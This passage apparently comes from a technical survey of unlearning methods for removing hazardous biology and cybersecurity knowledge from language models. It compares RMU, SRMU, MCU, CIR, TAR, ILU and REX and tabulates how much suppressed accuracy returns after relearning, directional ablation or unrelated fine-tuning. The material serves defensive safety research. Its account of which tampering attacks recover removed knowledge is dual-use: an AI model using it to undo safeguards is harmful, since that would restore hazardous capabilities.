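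For example, if f is (2, 1, 0.1) and r is (0.2, 1, 0.1), the scores are 2.40, 0.69 and 0.69, which scale to 1, 0.29 and 0.29. With signs (+, −, +) and c = 6, the target is (6, −1.73, 1.73). Most of the change is in the first entry, which is ten times larger on hazardous text.

This could help when the forget and retain sets overlap, where RMU does badly. Chen, Huang and colleagues report that SRMU still works when 20% to 30% of the vocabulary overlaps. With Wikitext as the retain set, the gain is small. SRMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy to 28.5% in biology and 25.8% in cybersecurity, compared with 28.8% and 28.0% for RMU in the same experiments. The MMLU scores were 57.1% for SRMU and 56.9% for RMU.

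The SRMU evaluation uses WMDP and MMLU accuracy, which don't measure how much knowledge an intervention could recover. The published algorithm computes the importance scores once, before training, so every hazardous token still has the same target. Directional ablation should therefore work on SRMU much as it does on RMU.

Another variant changes how the loss measures distance. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* replaces the squared distance with a cosine:

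forget term = average over forget-set tokens of 1 − cos(h(t), c·u)

The retain term likewise compares only the directions of the old and new activations. The reasoning is that direction matters more than length, which fits what normalisation does to each sublayer's input. The steering coefficient c no longer has any effect, because the cosine does not depend on length. But adding a long vector to the activations can bring the cosine close to 1 without removing any content.

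The method also adjusts the retain weight α during training. The paper combines forgetting and general ability in one score from 0 to 1. The variant scored higher than RMU on Mistral-7B (0.43 against 0.40), Qwen2.5-7B (0.33 against 0.30) and Olmo3-7B (0.35 against 0.28). On Llama-3.1-8B, the variant scored 0.00, probably because general accuracy fell to chance, which makes the score zero by definition. These are the developers' own results, and the score doesn't measure whether the knowledge can be recovered.

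### Unlearning along minor directions

Xiao and colleagues aim at relearning directly, which in their experiments quickly reversed changes along the dominant principal components. Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), leaves those directions out of the forget term. For RMU it becomes:

forget term = average over forget-set tokens of ‖P(h(t)) − c·u‖²

P(h) = h − Σ (h·vₖ) vₖ

The sum runs over K directions. The first, v₀, is the direction of the mean activation on the forget set, and the other K − 1 are those along which the activations vary most around that mean. P subtracts the activation's projection onto each direction. The activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the main experiments used K = 32 for cybersecurity and K = 8 for biology.

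The argument for this relies on the law for relearning given earlier and on a theorem that unlearning's expected squared change along a component is proportional to the variance of the base model's activations there. Most of the change therefore falls along a few dominant directions, where it is easiest to undo.

Xiao and colleagues add a reason why minor components might stay changed even after long training. Dominant components tend to encode what related texts share, such as their topic, so the gradients from different texts agree. Minor components encode details of individual texts. Training on one set of texts gives little consistent information about what these details should be in another, so the gradients for minor components mostly average out.

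The theorem fits RMU poorly. The proof assumes the target is small noise, with a squared size far below the variance along the largest component. RMU's target is a fixed vector whose squared norm is c², or 42 with the settings for Zephyr-7B. Dang and colleagues found that activations on hazardous text at layer 7 of that model start with norms below 6.5, so their variance along any one direction should be less than 42. The proof therefore leaves out the shared push towards u, which seems to be RMU's main effect.

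Xiao and colleagues report that the measured changes in an RMU model were largest along the dominant components, but they averaged those changes over the MLPs of all 32 layers. RMU's loss applies at only one layer, so the average may mostly reflect how later layers respond to altered input.

For example, suppose a hazardous activation is (3, 0, 1), the first axis is the only dominant direction, and c·u is (0, 6.5, 0). A perfect fit to RMU's loss turns the activation into (0, 6.5, 0), while a perfect fit to the MCU loss turns it into (3, 6.5, 0) because that loss ignores the first entry. MCU adds the same vector as RMU but trains the model to erase only the part of the activation outside the dominant direction.

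If the minor part holds the details that distinguish one answer from another, it is the right part to erase. But ablating the added vector would leave (3, 0, 0), most of the original activation. MCU could therefore resist relearning and still be vulnerable to ablation.

The reason for the projection is clearer for MLP Breaking. In the earlier example, the two old outputs were (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their mean lies along the first axis. Once P removes that axis, adding a shared vector along it no longer lowers the loss, so training has to remove the second entry, which distinguishes the tokens.

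### How much the minor-component variant recovers

The table shows accuracy on held-out questions before and after training on the other questions, with the share of the gap recovered in brackets. The base model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 57.6% in cybersecurity, 64.0% in biology and 68.4% on the dates of historical events. CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) is another method by Sondej and Yang.

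| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 (90%) | 26.7 → 49.8 (62%) | 33.0 → 64.3 (88%) |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 (87%) | 28.0 → 48.7 (58%) | 30.8 → 54.9 (64%) |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 (76%) | 27.9 → 47.6 (55%) | 30.7 → 37.4 (18%) |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 (45%) | 32.2 → 39.5 (23%) | 31.7 → 33.7 (5%) |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 (45%) | 22.1 → 29.7 (18%) | 32.7 → 39.4 (19%) |
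| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 (18%) | 22.8 → 26.4 (9%) | 25.9 → 30.9 (12%) |

MCU alone hardly changes how much hazardous accuracy an RMU model regains. Combining it with CIR works much better. CIR works on a different part of the process, the weight update, which is the product of a layer's input and the gradient at its output. CIR removes the dominant directions from both before multiplying them.

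In an RMU model, this should make training rely less on patterns of neurons that fire on nearly all hazardous text, which make RMU's change easy to cancel. If training has to use patterns specific to a few texts instead, relearning on other texts may leave many of those patterns unchanged.

CIR also lowers MMLU scores far less than RMU does. The base model scored 65.1%. The RMU models in this comparison scored 52.8% after unlearning cybersecurity and 45.5% after unlearning biology, while the CIR models scored 64.1% and 63.7%.

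RMU loses far more here than the single point that Li and colleagues reported for Zephyr-7B. One likely reason is that Xiao and colleagues used web text on biology and computing as the retain set, and RMU is known to work badly when the retain set is close to the forget set. They also trained all of the model's weights, rather than only those in three layers. The comparison may therefore understate how well RMU works when it is well tuned, though better tuning wouldn't necessarily make the unlearning last.

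The test sets are also tiny. The researchers started with 203 cybersecurity questions and 144 biology questions and held out a fifth for testing, or about 41 and 29. For ordinary accuracy near 50%, the margin of error would be about 15 points in cybersecurity and 18 in biology. The actual uncertainty should be smaller, because the score is the average probability the model assigns to the right letter, and every method is tested on the same questions. Still, the one-point differences between RMU and RMU + MCU are too small to distinguish the two methods.

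The larger differences are more convincing, since they are in the same direction on all three sets of facts. RMU + CIR + MCU rebounds less partly because its initial unlearning is weaker, leaving accuracy at about 32% instead of 28%, but its accuracy after relearning is also lower. For MLP Breaking, Xiao and colleagues compared models that started within half a point of each other. Adding MCU to CIR still lowered accuracy after relearning from 38.9% to 32.6% in cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% in biology.

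The choice of which directions the projection removes also matters, at least for the MLP Breaking loss. When that loss was combined with CIR, removing 32 random directions left cybersecurity accuracy at 37.6% after relearning, about the same as removing none. Removing the dominant directions lowered it to 31.6%. The result in biology was similar.

Adding sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) can make RMU more resistant to relearning than adding MCU does. SAM looks for weights where small changes don't affect the loss much. After relearning, RMU with CIR and SAM scored 33.0% in biology, compared with 39.5% with CIR and MCU. Its MMLU score was also lower, at 57.2% compared with 63.5%, so some of its resistance to relearning may be general damage to the model.

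In a harder test, the researchers trained unlearned models to match the base model's MLP activations, which tries to undo the change directly. A model unlearned by gradient ascent returned to the base model's accuracy, while the accuracy of one unlearned by MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU rose only from 23.9% to 28.0% in biology. Anyone who has the base model doesn't need to repair the unlearned one, so the test is useful mainly as a measure of how much knowledge remains. Neither this test nor the experiments on Gemma and Qwen models included RMU with MCU, so the evidence for that combination comes from one model and from the researchers who developed the method.

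### Training against later tampering

A developer can also train the model to withstand attempts to reverse unlearning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, TAR. Its first stage resembles RMU in mapping activations on hazardous text to noise. The second stage simulates attacks. In outline, it fine-tunes a copy of the current weights as an attacker might, measures how much hazardous ability has returned, and adjusts the original weights so that less would return next time.

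If θ stands for the current weights and A(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the added term has this general form:

tamper-resistance term = average over simulated attacks of L(A(θ))

where L is low when the attacked model still can't do the hazardous task. RMU's loss, by contrast, depends only on the model as it is before anyone attacks it. Nothing in it distinguishes a change that five abstracts can undo from one that would take a whole textbook.

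The noise in the first step could also matter, because if the noise target differs between tokens, no single direction describes the change, and ablating one direction would restore little. Such targets are also harder to learn, since a few neurons can't meet them by adding the same vector at every token.

The simulation covers only the attacks that the developer includes. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that tamper-resistant methods still leave the suppressed knowledge in the released weights. It cites Qi and colleagues (2025), who found that later training routinely undoes safeguards on open models.

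ILU, a method from 2025, has a similar goal but doesn't simulate attacks step by step. It adds an invariance objective meant to keep unlearning intact when someone later trains the model for an unrelated task. Such objectives generally penalise large gradients on several kinds of data, so that ordinary training on any one of them changes the weights little. This would be a sensible remedy if unrelated training undoes RMU by correcting the small errors that RMU leaves on ordinary text.

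The informal 2026 replication on Llama-3-8B-Instruct used a variant of RMU with ILU, so somebody outside the team that proposed ILU has tested it at least once. The table compares the variant's biology accuracy after ablation, given earlier, with its biology accuracy after training on school mathematics. The base model scored 73.2%.

| Intervention | RMU | ILU-RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation of the added direction | 28.0 → 53.9 (57%) | 34.3 → 57.9 (61%) |
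| Training on school mathematics | 28.1 → 69.5 (92%) | 34.0 → 57.8 (61%) |

After the mathematics training, the ILU model was still 15 points below the base model, while the RMU model had nearly caught up. ILU seems to work at least partly as designed. The ILU model's MMLU score fell by 5.9 points during this training, compared with 3.3 for the RMU model, so a general loss of ability could explain a little of the difference. The two models also came from different research groups, and their other training settings may have differed.

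ILU did not make the model more resistant to ablation. After ablation, the ILU model regained slightly more of its lost accuracy than the RMU model did, from a higher starting point. That makes sense if ILU changes how easily training can move the weights but leaves a shared vector in the activations, since ablation edits the activations without changing the weights. Resistance to relearning therefore isn't evidence that the knowledge was removed, because ablation could still recover most of the accuracy.

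### Moving the knowledge into parts that can be removed

All these variants change the values of a model's weights without removing any. Jin and colleagues propose deleting some of the weights instead. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer's MLP consists of many smaller networks called experts. A router sends each token to only a few of them.

REX first adds new experts to each layer. It counts how often the router chooses each existing expert on hazardous and on general text, then copies those with the largest difference between the two counts. In the next round of training, both kinds of text update the router, but hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text only the old ones. Further loss terms steer hazardous tokens towards the new experts and keep general tokens away from them. The model also processes general text without the new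 experts, so the old ones keep their general abilities. The researchers hope that the old experts' hazardous knowledge fades.

The developer then removes the new experts and uses a light round of RMU to suppress the knowledge that REX failed to move out of the other weights.

Jin and colleagues tested REX on three models, including the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. After ordinary further training on 250 million tokens, the biology accuracy of an RMU version of this model rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. The REX version rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. The RMU version therefore regained 87% of the accuracy it had lost, and the REX version about 20%. These results also extend the earlier findings about RMU to a much larger and newer model, where RMU didn't bring accuracy near chance even before the further training.

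The comparison isn't quite like for like. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer reattaches the removed experts before further training and removes them again afterwards. Hazardous knowledge that returns during training can then collect in the experts and be removed with them. This suits a developer who wants to keep improving a model before releasing it, and perhaps offer the full version to approved researchers. But anyone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so any hazardous knowledge that their training restores would stay in the model.
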